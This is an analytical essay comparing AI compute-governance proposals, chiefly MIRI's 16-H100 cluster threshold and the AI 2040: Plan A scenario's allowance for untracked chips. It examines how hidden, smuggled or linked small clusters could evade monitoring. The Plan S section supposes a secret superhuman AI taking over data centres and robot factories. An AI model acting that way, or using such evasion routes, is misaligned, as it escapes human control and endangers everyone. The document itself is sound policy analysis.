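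The limit on post-training is a bigger problem for this argument, because 16 unmonitored H100s can reach it in 73 days. Memory would be an obstacle for the largest models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models at about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves little room for the extra data that training needs. Smaller open models would fit. To make an illegal post-training run take two years as well, MIRI would have to set the threshold below two chips.

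Rearranging the formula shows what the choice of 16 depends on:

number of chips = training limit ÷ (time × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gives a threshold of 16 chips if an illegal run has to take two years to reach it. The threshold would be 32 chips for one year and eight for four years. With the European Union's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-year threshold would be about 160 chips.

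MIRI doesn't explain why the training time should be two years. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, its fullest account of the training limits, notes only that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and "might be detected". Leading runs last two to four months, so a limit of 32 chips would already make an illegal run several times longer than normal. Lowering the limit to 16 adds a safety margin, which is sensible if 4-bit training works.

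### Who owns 16 H100s

In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Scher and colleagues write that very few individuals own more than that many, and that nobody would exceed the threshold by accident with a few old games consoles. They chose the 10²² FLOP limit for a similar reason, since a hobbyist would have to run half a million dollars' worth of chips for a week to reach it.

This is a good reason not to set a very low threshold, but it supports a threshold of eight chips almost as well, since eight cost about $250,000. It also applies only to individuals. A university department, a hospital or a small AI company might well own 20 H100s, and would then have to move the chips or accept inspectors.

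If computing power keeps getting cheaper by 30% a year, the rate Aguirre cites, hardware as fast as 16 H100s will cost about $84,000 in five years. The agreement would slow the price decline, since it restricts research into more efficient AI chips and lets the United States and China cap annual production. If a government adopted the threshold without those restrictions, it would apply to more people every year.

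### Finding small clusters

Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They set the threshold at 16 partly because lower ones would be increasingly hard to enforce.

An appendix to the agreement sets target dates for registering clusters of each size. The training times below again assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

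| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would register each cluster of 16 to 1,000 chips at about the time it could finish an illegal run, which leaves very little room for delay. If a hidden cluster of 100 H100s started training on the first day and inspectors found it on day 100, the run would be about 85% complete.

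The timetable also conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V. A company with 20 undeclared H100s would put its government in breach after four months, but the drafters don't expect the search for clusters of that size to finish until the second year.

The tools for finding clusters change as the clusters get smaller. Satellites and electricity records are useful for sites with 10,000 chips and useless for sites with 100. For a government searching its own territory, the drafters rate sales records as very useful down to 1,000 chips but unreliable at 100. At 16, they rely mainly on four methods:

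- a legal duty to report clusters
- payments to owners who bring in their chips
- police officers who pose as buyers or sellers
- monitoring of the black market

A foreign government checking on a rival has fewer options. It can't run police stings in the other country, and a reporting duty helps only if the rival passes on honest figures. For this case, the drafters rely more on whistleblowers. They also allow challenge inspections, but at most 20 a year in any one country, and each needs the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would make more than 6,000 sets of 16, so 20 inspections a year would hardly make a difference.

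The difficulty of detecting small clusters is therefore an argument for a higher threshold. It explains why MIRI didn't choose eight, but if detection were the only concern, 1,000 would be better than 16. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it gave practical monitoring fairly little weight.

The long time a small cluster needs to complete an illegal run makes this weakness less serious. If the authorities had a 50% chance each year of finding any given hidden set of 16 chips, they would find about three in four sets before an illegal run could finish. But they would find only about one in eight before the 73-day post-training run finished.

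### Training that nobody checks

Scher and colleagues write that the training 16 H100s can do "in a realistic time frame" probably poses minimal risk. They note that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless, but that better algorithms could change this.

In 100 days, a realistic time frame, 16 H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well over 10²². No inspectors enforce the list of approved methods on undeclared chips, so a developer could use any new method they had invented or obtained.

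MIRI describes its limits as two gambles. One is that nobody can train superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The other is that nobody can do it with 10²² FLOP using algorithms developed illegally afterwards. Because small clusters escape inspection, the second gamble in practice extends to about 10²³ FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem, but is more worried about large hidden clusters.

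This reason supports a low threshold without favouring 16 over eight or 32. It also applies only to training. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. If a developer created a catastrophically dangerous model before the agreement took effect, governments would need to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, so a threshold of 16 would be too high. MIRI's choice of 16 therefore depends on existing models being safe to use.

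### If the threshold has to fall

Halving the threshold to eight H100-equivalents, which the drafters think may prove necessary, would double the length of an illegal training run to four years. But a twofold improvement in algorithms would cancel that gain, and at the rate Scher and colleagues use, such an improvement takes less than eight months.

Further cuts would soon reach ordinary computers, since four halvings take the threshold from 16 chips to one. Barnett warns that each reduction makes tracking harder and more intrusive. He thinks limits on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Lowering the threshold can offset a few improvements that slip past the restrictions on research,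 but it can't offset normal progress for long.

One commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much computation in just over a day. The commenter concludes that governments couldn't enforce a ban at that level and should design a plan that doesn't depend on one. If the estimate is right, MIRI's agreement and every other hardware rule would fail at any threshold. MIRI can reply that nobody knows whether the estimate is right, and that the agreement still helps if the true figure is higher.

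### The case for 64

Another commenter thought 16 was too strict. By one estimate, the largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 16 H100s, in 16-bit at 50% utilisation, such a run would take about 1,981 years, far longer than any halt is likely to last. The commenter argued that governments could allow larger clusters because those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe. The commenter suggested setting the threshold so that training a model to match the best of the time would take about 50 years, assuming that better algorithms would cut the computation needed to a tenth. That gives a threshold of about 64 H100s.

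One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement comes from the training limit. The commenter wanted to stop small clusters from training models that match the largest current ones, while MIRI wants to stop them from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 as much computation. The drafter also recommended using 8-bit speeds, which halves the commenter's answer from 64 to 32. Other readers said that such a large run wouldn't fit in the memory of 16 chips, and that algorithms had improved much more than tenfold over the past 50 years.

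The drafter pointed to MIRI's post, which gives three reasons for the lower limit. First, it is hard to know a model's abilities before training it, since even forecasts of how well it will predict text assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Second, MIRI thought the best models might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had said they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Third, MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later, when 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model.

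MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The analogy supports a limit well below the current frontier, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 500 times lower rather than 50. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-year calculation would allow about 160 chips, more than the commenter asked for.

Politicians would also be reluctant to accept a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A third commenter pointed out that it is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the threshold for a frontier model in SB 53, a California law. The commenter thought political feasibility had determined those two figures. A drafter agreed and said the post had focused on safety.

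The commenter's case for 64 has weakened since then. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If 10²⁶ replaces 5 × 10²⁶ in the commenter's calculation, the threshold drops from 64 H100s to about 13, or to six in 8-bit, both below MIRI's 16.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, made a more general criticism, calling Kaplan's figure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, because unmonitored hardware might already be enough to train dangerous models, or might soon be. Another user replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Even a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take 16 H100s about 200 years, so the danger would come from larger hidden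 clusters or from better algorithms. But the gap between MIRI's limit and the frontier is smaller than the drafters believed when they answered the commenter.

### Gaming cards and desktop GPUs

After the philosopher William MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, online commenters discussed which GPUs the rule would cover. One said that people who read "more than eight GPUs" would probably think of the cards in gaming PCs. The book's website had described AI chips as typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than ordinary computer processors. A critic replied that the website should have compared them with gaming GPUs, because owners of gaming GPUs would encounter the rule first.

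A drafter who had helped write that part of the website defended the comparison, saying it shows how burdensome the treaty would be. The drafter thought that banning the best gaming GPUs would be "not so bad", while banning laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. But the drafter conceded that an H100 is probably less than ten times as powerful as a top consumer GPU. NVIDIA also sells desktop GPUs for AI work, which the drafter expected the treaty to control. These are often at least a third as powerful as its data-centre chips.

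If an H100 equals ten gaming cards, the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to 160 cards. If it equals only three, the ratio for desktop AI cards, the threshold corresponds to 48, still more than any ordinary household owns. The memory limit that MIRI added later could be stricter. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so 41 of them exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A gaming café with 45 PCs using this card would own a covered chip cluster, because the agreement counts chips in the same building together.

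MIRI hasn't settled the wording that determines whether the café is affected. The definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the memory on gaming cards. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which announced the change, describes the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't have. The definition of an AI chip is also open, and the drafter in the MacAskill discussion had no strong opinion about it.

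Individual gamers have more reason to worry about the transfer rules, which have no minimum size. If an RTX 5090 counted as an AI chip, those rules, read literally, would apply to the sale of a single used card. Excluding gaming cards would avoid this, but would also let someone build a large training cluster from them. A better solution would be to count gaming cards towards the cluster threshold and exempt small private sales from the transfer rules.

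### Small clusters that work together

The two-year calculation assumes that the 16 chips work alone. In a 2026 summary of its research, MIRI reported that spreading one training run over many linked sites could undermine limits on computing power, even if every site is too small to require monitoring. The recommended countermeasures are chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

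MIRI added the memory limit because it recognised that its ban on linking small clusters might be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests that if the limit isn't enough, governments could lower the threshold, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. Each option would increase surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just on their share of the world's total. A limit on the size of each cluster does little to control that number. A hundred sites could each keep 16 H100s without exceeding the threshold, for a total of 1,600.

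## AI 2040: Plan A, which limits the untracked share of all chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. *Plan A* builds the deal around the worldwide number of hidden chips rather than a cluster size. It estimates how much of the world's AI hardware a government could hide from the other side, and then how long the deal could safely last with that much missing.

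Plan A is a managed slowdown, so it permits far more than MIRI's agreement does. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a recommendation told as a year-by-year story. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, and arrives in 2040 with one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal affairs outlet, that this differs from pausing until 2040 and then going as fast as possible. Companies keep training better models during the 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The economy meanwhile roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan.

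### Where the 98.5% comes from

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a listed co-author, explains the tracking in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new chips, which is fairly easy because so few companies design or make them. They then look for existing chips, most of which are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. They trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Alexander reports that the authors expect this search to find 98.5% of existing chips.

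A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, quotes an estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects. A competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The authors are 80% confident in that range, provided the United States does its own part competently. Alexander's remaining 1.5% is therefore close to the top of that range.

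In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Untracked share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end of the range) | 200,000 |
| 0.75% (the authors' median of 1.5 million) | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% (high end of the range) | 2.8 million |
| 1.5% (Alexander's figure) | 3 million |

Tracking today is much worse than this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which researchers linked about 78% of frontier AI chips to an owner. Governments with access to sales records should do better, but smuggling makes those records unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country, and NVIDIA's customer lists wouldn't show where those chips ended up.

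Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could declare them when the deal began. They would also be only about 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million. So the estimate doesn't rule out 98.5%, though it makes customer records look like the weakest part of the method. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

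Electricity use is a better reason for optimism. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, the median hidden project would draw 1.5 gigawatts, although newer chips would need less power. In the scenario, China builds a covert project under a hydroelectric dam.

### How long a hidden project would take

MIRI chose how long an illegal training run should take and derived a number of chips from it. "AI 2040: Plan A" instead starts with the number of chips a rival might hide and estimates how long the rival would need to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Alexander reports the estimate as somewhat more than a decade for a project with 1.5% of the world's chips. The two countries need to get what they want from the deal by then.

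The calculation depends on how much having fewer chips slows AI research. Kokotajlo guesses that research with a tenth of the computing power would go about a third as fast. A defender of the plan, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading labs had before the deal. By Kokotajlo's rule, it would work at about a fifth of their speed, so research that took a leading lab two years would take the covert project about ten.

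None of this stops the project from training large models. If it could link 1.5 million H100-equivalents and run them at 40% utilisation, it would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under half an hour. Scher and colleagues worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Plan A gives more weight to the hidden share of all chips, on the expectation that danger will come from a project that overtakes everyone else. If a model just beyond today's best could escape human control, a hidden share of 1.5% would be far too large.

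Better algorithms would also shorten the decade. A covert project can copy algorithms but not chips, so "AI 2040: Plan A" would hold back algorithmic progress and let the legal supply of chips grow. If that supply grew tenfold, the share made up by 3 million hidden chips would fall from 1.5% of the total to about 0.15%.

The plan also requires companies to publish their research, which seems to give the covert project the research it lacks. The requirement is meant to slow research by making firms invest less in discoveries they can't keep secret. When an interviewer argued that publication might attract researchers instead, Romeo Dean, a co-author, accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

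### Inside the monitored data centres

Tracked chips go to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites" and which the other country's auditors may inspect. Kokotajlo described two kinds to Lawfare. One runs finished models for customers, whose conversations stay as private as they are now. The other trains new models and does research, and publishes what it does. Inspectors would come from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland.

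To keep the first kind from training models, the operators would limit how fast its GPUs can exchange data. A full update to a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes in 8-bit numbers, so sending it over a link of 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours. The same link could easily carry the text of a chatbot's answers. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken this barrier, as they would weaken Aguirre's lists of approved connections.

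The growing supply of legal chips makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. If the deal collapsed after the world's computing power had grown a hundredfold, Kokotajlo estimates that the race to superintelligence would run about ten times faster than before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls these extra chips "dry tinder". AI 2040: Plan A proposes giving both countries switches that can destroy the new data centres. In case someone sabotages the switches, it suggests that the United States build its new sites in Mongolia and China build its sites in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

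Much of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection, as not started or not on track. He also thinks the exposed data centres could tempt a country to strike first, since each side would fear losing its own.

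### A worldwide allowance in place of a cluster threshold

Alexander lists the plan's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, buyers of AI chips and the data centres that host the chips must register and accept inspections. Buyers need permission to resell their chips. Data centres must be secure against cyberattack. Those that train models must also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they are running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

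The list sets no minimum cluster size for these rules. A university that bought eight H100s would have to register as a customer, although MIRI's agreement would let it keep eight it already owned without moving them to a declared facility. But the plan would still work if many such universities never registered, because ten thousand of them with 16 H100s each would hold 160,000 chips, less than 0.1% of the scenario's total.

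A worldwide allowance for untracked chips is more lenient toward small owners than a cluster threshold, and it doesn't depend on finding every server room. It also covers small sets of chips that work together. AI 2040: Plan A assumes the worst case, in which one government has all the untracked chips.

The allowance can't replace rules for individual owners. If auditors discovered that 3% of the world's chips were missing, they would know the deal was in trouble but not who had broken it. They also can't calculate a share without knowing the total. Suppose a factory secretly made 4 million H100-equivalents on top of the recorded 200 million. Auditors could then account for every recorded chip and still miss about 2% of the real total. Friedman similarly objects to Alexander's claim that the deal is "trustless", meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman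 argues that both countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware.

### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Plan A leaves consumer hardware alone for now. Alexander reports an estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He writes that the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not secretly. Small chips also work together badly. He puts the largest decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used dedicated AI chips in different places.

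The exemption would end if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present level. Governments would then have two options, which they could combine:

- Under cap-and-trade, they would limit the total output of ordinary chips and let manufacturers buy and sell shares of it. Alexander compares the effect on buyers to a tax.
- Manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. Governments wouldn't limit the number of redesigned chips.

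Alexander presents this as a precaution against an economic boom driven by AI. But he says that output would double by the mid-2030s at present growth rates, well before the deal ends. The trigger also depends only on hardware. If better algorithms halved the computation a frontier model needs, a covert project would need 2.5 to 5% of today's chips, even if chip production did not increase.

Alexander's readers doubted that regulators could tell AI chips from others, as MIRI's critics had with desktop GPUs. AI and computer graphics both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers, and one reader asked how a chip could block that operation only for AI. Another reader, who runs a home computer built from old server parts, feared losing it or having to accept a chip that restricts what its owner can do with it.

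A defender of the plan replied that laws often set arbitrary thresholds. US food inspectors, for example, object to apple butter that averages four or more rodent hairs per 100 grams. A critic answered that rodent hair doesn't make apple butter more valuable, whereas chipmakers would earn a great deal from a chip just below the threshold. The critic argued that regulators would therefore have to keep widening the definition until it covered nearly every computer.

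The defender is right about the most expensive chips, since nobody buys a $40,000 H100 to play games. The distinction is less clear for cheaper chips. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank IAPS, some gaming GPUs suit certain computing-intensive work and could substitute for data-centre GPUs, yet are largely exempt from US export controls. A regulator could count the best gaming cards as AI chips and leave out phones and laptops, but the rule would then cover many of the people Alexander wants to reassure.

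### The surveillance objection

Several critics called chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander answers that Plan A would regulate chips roughly as the United States regulates Xanax, an addictive anxiety drug. The factories that make it must register and submit to inspection, pharmacies must prove they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs only about $14 and most people never notice the rules.

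He expects the plan to move chipmaking from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. Chip prices might rise by a few percent, but the usual yearly fall in the cost of computing power would soon outweigh that. He also points out that hardly anyone objected when the Trump administration required chipmakers in January 2026 to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers.

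The comparison with drug regulation is fair for factories and large buyers, which are few and used to inspectors. It is weaker for the remote switch, because drug laws give China no similar power over American pharmacies. Drug rules can also tolerate more leakage. They would still mostly work if 5% of pills went astray, but 5% of AI chips would be more than three times the untracked share that Alexander's decade depends on. A government that kept missing the target would face pressure to search smaller and smaller owners, which would make the critics' fears much more reasonable.

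Alexander concedes that the plan would restrict some freedoms. Besides the heavier regulation and the possible tax on consumer hardware, it would bar companies after 2030 from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He says the ban needs no surveillance because it applies to a few large companies and nobody would search private computers for existing models. He is less confident than the authors that governments would also adopt the plan's safeguards against concentrated power. A less idealistic government could ban open models but drop the requirement to publish research.

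Alexander pointed out that banks and chatbot companies already monitor their customers, but one reader considered this a reason to remove existing controls before adding more.

### Plan S and the chip supply chain

The scenario also describes a stricter option, Plan S, for "shut it all down". The authors told a critic that it might even be better than Plan A, but they don't recommend it because they expect a long halt to break down before anyone has made superintelligence safe. Alexander cites two arms control agreements as precedents: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A could break down too. Friedman notes that its authors give it a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

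A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a version of Plan S whose effects would outlast its treaty. The two countries would destroy many of their GPUs, along with the chip factories and the lithography machines that supply them. If the deal failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another. The commenter also trusted governments much more to control factories and machines than to slow algorithmic progress, which would require officials to judge whether each new training trick was dangerous.

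One author replied that hidden chips would matter more in a world where most legal chips were gone. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little, since it would have about 0.05% of all chips at the start and a smaller share as the total grew. Without most of the legal chips, the same 100,000 GPUs might be the most powerful AI cluster anywhere, and its owners could improve their algorithms for years while everyone else made no progress.

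The commenter thought that countries frightened enough to destroy their own factories wouldn't try this, and that spies would probably catch any that did. The commenter also estimated that GPUs wear out after about five years, and nobody would be making replacements. Under Plan A, a secret superhuman AI could take over the huge data centres and robot factories that the plan encourages countries to build, whereas after a shutdown it would have to start with very little. The author didn't think the answer was obvious.

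Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. In comments collected in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people and AI systems working together on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. But he doesn't think an attempt would be hopeless, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

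A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, suggested a middle course that one of the scenario's authors considers competitive with Plan A. Governments would tightly restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. The staff member thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If the deal failed, fewer chips would be available for rapid AI development. But the total number of chips would grow more slowly than under Plan A, so a hidden stock would not shrink as a share of the total in the same way.

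## The thresholds compared: registration, licensing, declared sites and prohibition

Plan A estimates how many of the world's chips could go missing, while the other plans set a size threshold for individual clusters. The table lists the figures by size, with FLOP/s converted to H100s at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip.

| Plan | Published number | H100-equivalents | What happens above it | Who may change it |
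|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 | 8 | International monitoring | Not stated |
| MIRI's agreement | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | The agency's Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China together |
| ControlAI's compute licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 101 | The data centre needs a licence | The regulator's AI Safety Board |
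| Aguirre's lower threshold | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | about 1,011 | The cluster needs continuing permission from a remote governor | Not stated |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | about 101,000 | The owner must report the cluster | The Commerce Department |
| Aguirre's inference cap | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 101,000 | Nobody may run a model at this speed | An international agency, after talks with its members |
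| Plan A | Up to 1.5% of the world's chips untracked | No cluster size; about 3 million chips in total | Chip buyers and data centres of any size must register | Nobody, because it is an estimate |

Neither the US order nor the plans of ControlAI and Aguirre name a number format. Counting in 8-bit would halve the number of chips in each of their rows. A regulator would also need to know each chip's actual speed. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Trump administration's January 2026 rules on chip sales already require chipmakers to have an outside laboratory confirm that their chips are no faster than reported.

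Keep the Future Human lets the international agency raise or lower the caps, but doesn't specify who could change the lower threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The US president or a federal agency would introduce it, so presumably either could revise it.

Plan A's 1.5% is a fairly pessimistic estimate, not a limit that anyone would enforce. One of its authors puts the covert project in the story at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total. The limit that the United States and China control in *Introducing Plan A* is a ceiling on AI capability, which they raise together.

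### A lower number is not always a stricter rule

Aguirre's ban applies above a threshold more than 6,000 times higher than MIRI's. Owners who cross MIRI's threshold can keep their chips, but they can no longer choose where to put them or use them without monitoring. MIRI's proposed agreement sets no maximum size for a declared cluster, so a company in a member country could keep a million H100s as long as inspectors could monitor them.

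ControlAI's threshold is six times higher than MIRI's, yet crossing it could be worse for an owner, because the regulator can refuse a licence. But ControlAI's brief doesn't require foreign inspectors on site. A bank with confidential data might therefore prefer to apply for the licence, while a startup that couldn't survive a refusal might prefer the inspectors.

Aguirre's lower threshold gives an authority tighter control than either of these, because his governor could stop a cluster within hours.

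The two rules at 10²⁰ share a number but differ in what they require and what they measure. The US order required the owner of such a cluster to file a report, while Aguirre would forbid anyone to run a model at that speed. The order covered a cluster even if it was switched off, while Aguirre's cap applies to the speed at which a model actually runs.

Apart from the US order, the hardware rules get stricter as their thresholds rise, from a rule about location to a licence, then continuing permission, then a ban. This roughly matches Heim and Koessler's recommendation that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. MIRI departs from their advice mainly in its training limits, since it would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of ControlAI's threshold for requiring a licence.

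### Four owners under each plan

Suppose a university lab owns 12 H100s (about $375,000 at mid-2025 prices), a hospital 64 (about $2 million), a cloud company 2,000 (about $63 million) and an AI developer 200,000 (about $6.3 billion). All four are American, and each keeps its chips in one building on a fast network.

| H100s owned | US order | ControlAI | Aguirre | MIRI | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
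| 12 | No duty | No licence | No governor | Chips may stay where they are | Register and accept inspection |
| 64 | No duty | Licence only if the regulator counts in 8-bit | No governor | Declared facility | Register and accept inspection |
| 2,000 | No duty | Licence | Governor's permission | Declared facility | Register and accept inspection |
| 200,000 | Report the cluster | Licence | Governor's permission, and a cap on the speed of any one model | Declared facility | Register and accept inspection |

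The university lab has the fewest duties under most of the plans. MIRI's agreement would forbid the lab from linking its chips with another lab's to form a larger cluster, and would require it to get approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. ControlAI would ban the lab, like everyone else, from building certain dangerous kinds of AI. Aguirre's plan would require manufacturers to build basic controls into new chips, including any the lab bought.

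As written, Plan A is the strictest with this lab, which would have to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling a chip. Alexander also writes that all existing chips would go to audited data centres, which, taken literally, would include the lab's 12. The deal could easily work without them, so a real version would probably exempt small owners, but his account doesn't include an exemption.

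The hospital's 64 chips can perform 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 16-bit, which is below ControlAI's threshold, or 1.3 × 10¹⁷ in 8-bit, which is above it. ControlAI doesn't specify which precision to use, so it is unclear whether the hospital needs a licence. MIRI's rule is clear about the number of chips, but the hospital could keep them in its own server room only if that became a declared facility. Otherwise, it might have to move them to a larger site and use them over the internet.

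The cloud company crosses three of the thresholds but has nothing to report under the US order, because its cluster is only 2% of the reportable size. ControlAI would require it to hold an operating licence and check who its customers are. Aguirre would let it compute only with the governor's approval. Under MIRI's agreement, it could keep renting out its chips for running existing models, but inspectors would watch for prohibited training.

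If an intelligence agency owned the 2,000 chips, MIRI's rules would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, as they would at other sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement easier to accept, but concede that it could also look unfair. A rival government might reasonably object to inspectors making fewer visits to the sites that worry it most.

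The AI developer would be able to keep all 200,000 chips under every plan in the table. (The table leaves out the data-centre cap in *A Narrow Path*, for which Miotti gave no figure.) What changes is how the developer could use them:

- The US order forbade nothing.
- ControlAI's compute licence would put the same duties on this developer as on the cloud company, although it has a hundred times as many chips. It would need a separate licence to train a large model.
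- Under Aguirre's plan, the developer could serve customers with every chip, but couldn't put more than about half of them to work at full speed on a single problem.
- Under MIRI's agreement, it could run existing models but not train a new one with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the agency made an exception for something like medical technology.
- Under Plan A, it could train more powerful models up to the shared ceiling. It would have to publish its research and the size of its training runs, and be able to prove what code it was running.

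Plan A is therefore much kinder to the largest owner than MIRI's agreement is, and harder on the smallest.

The developer's nationality would matter a great deal under MIRI's agreement. Only member countries could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. An otherwise identical company in a non-member country would have trouble buying even one replacement chip, and its government might be pressured to give up the company's existing chips.

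Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule for AI companies that has no chip threshold. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. They would then shift some of that power from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. In the proposal's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power, or 128,000 chips, on capabilities research. A 15% cap would leave 30,000 chips for that research.

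Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable system, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

### What a single rack crosses

The examples so far use H100s, but newer chips come in larger units. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is one rack of connected servers, and State of AI Report's *Compute Index* counts it as 72 GPUs. Each GPU performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit operations per second, meaning without the boost from sparsity. The whole rack therefore reaches:

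72 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s ≈ 182 H100-equivalents

One rack's speed is more than 11 times MIRI's limit, and its memory is about ten times the limit. The rack also exceeds ControlAI's threshold by 80%, so a company that bought a single one would need a licence. At the price Aguirre gives for B200s, about $50,000 each, the rack's GPUs would cost around $3.6 million.

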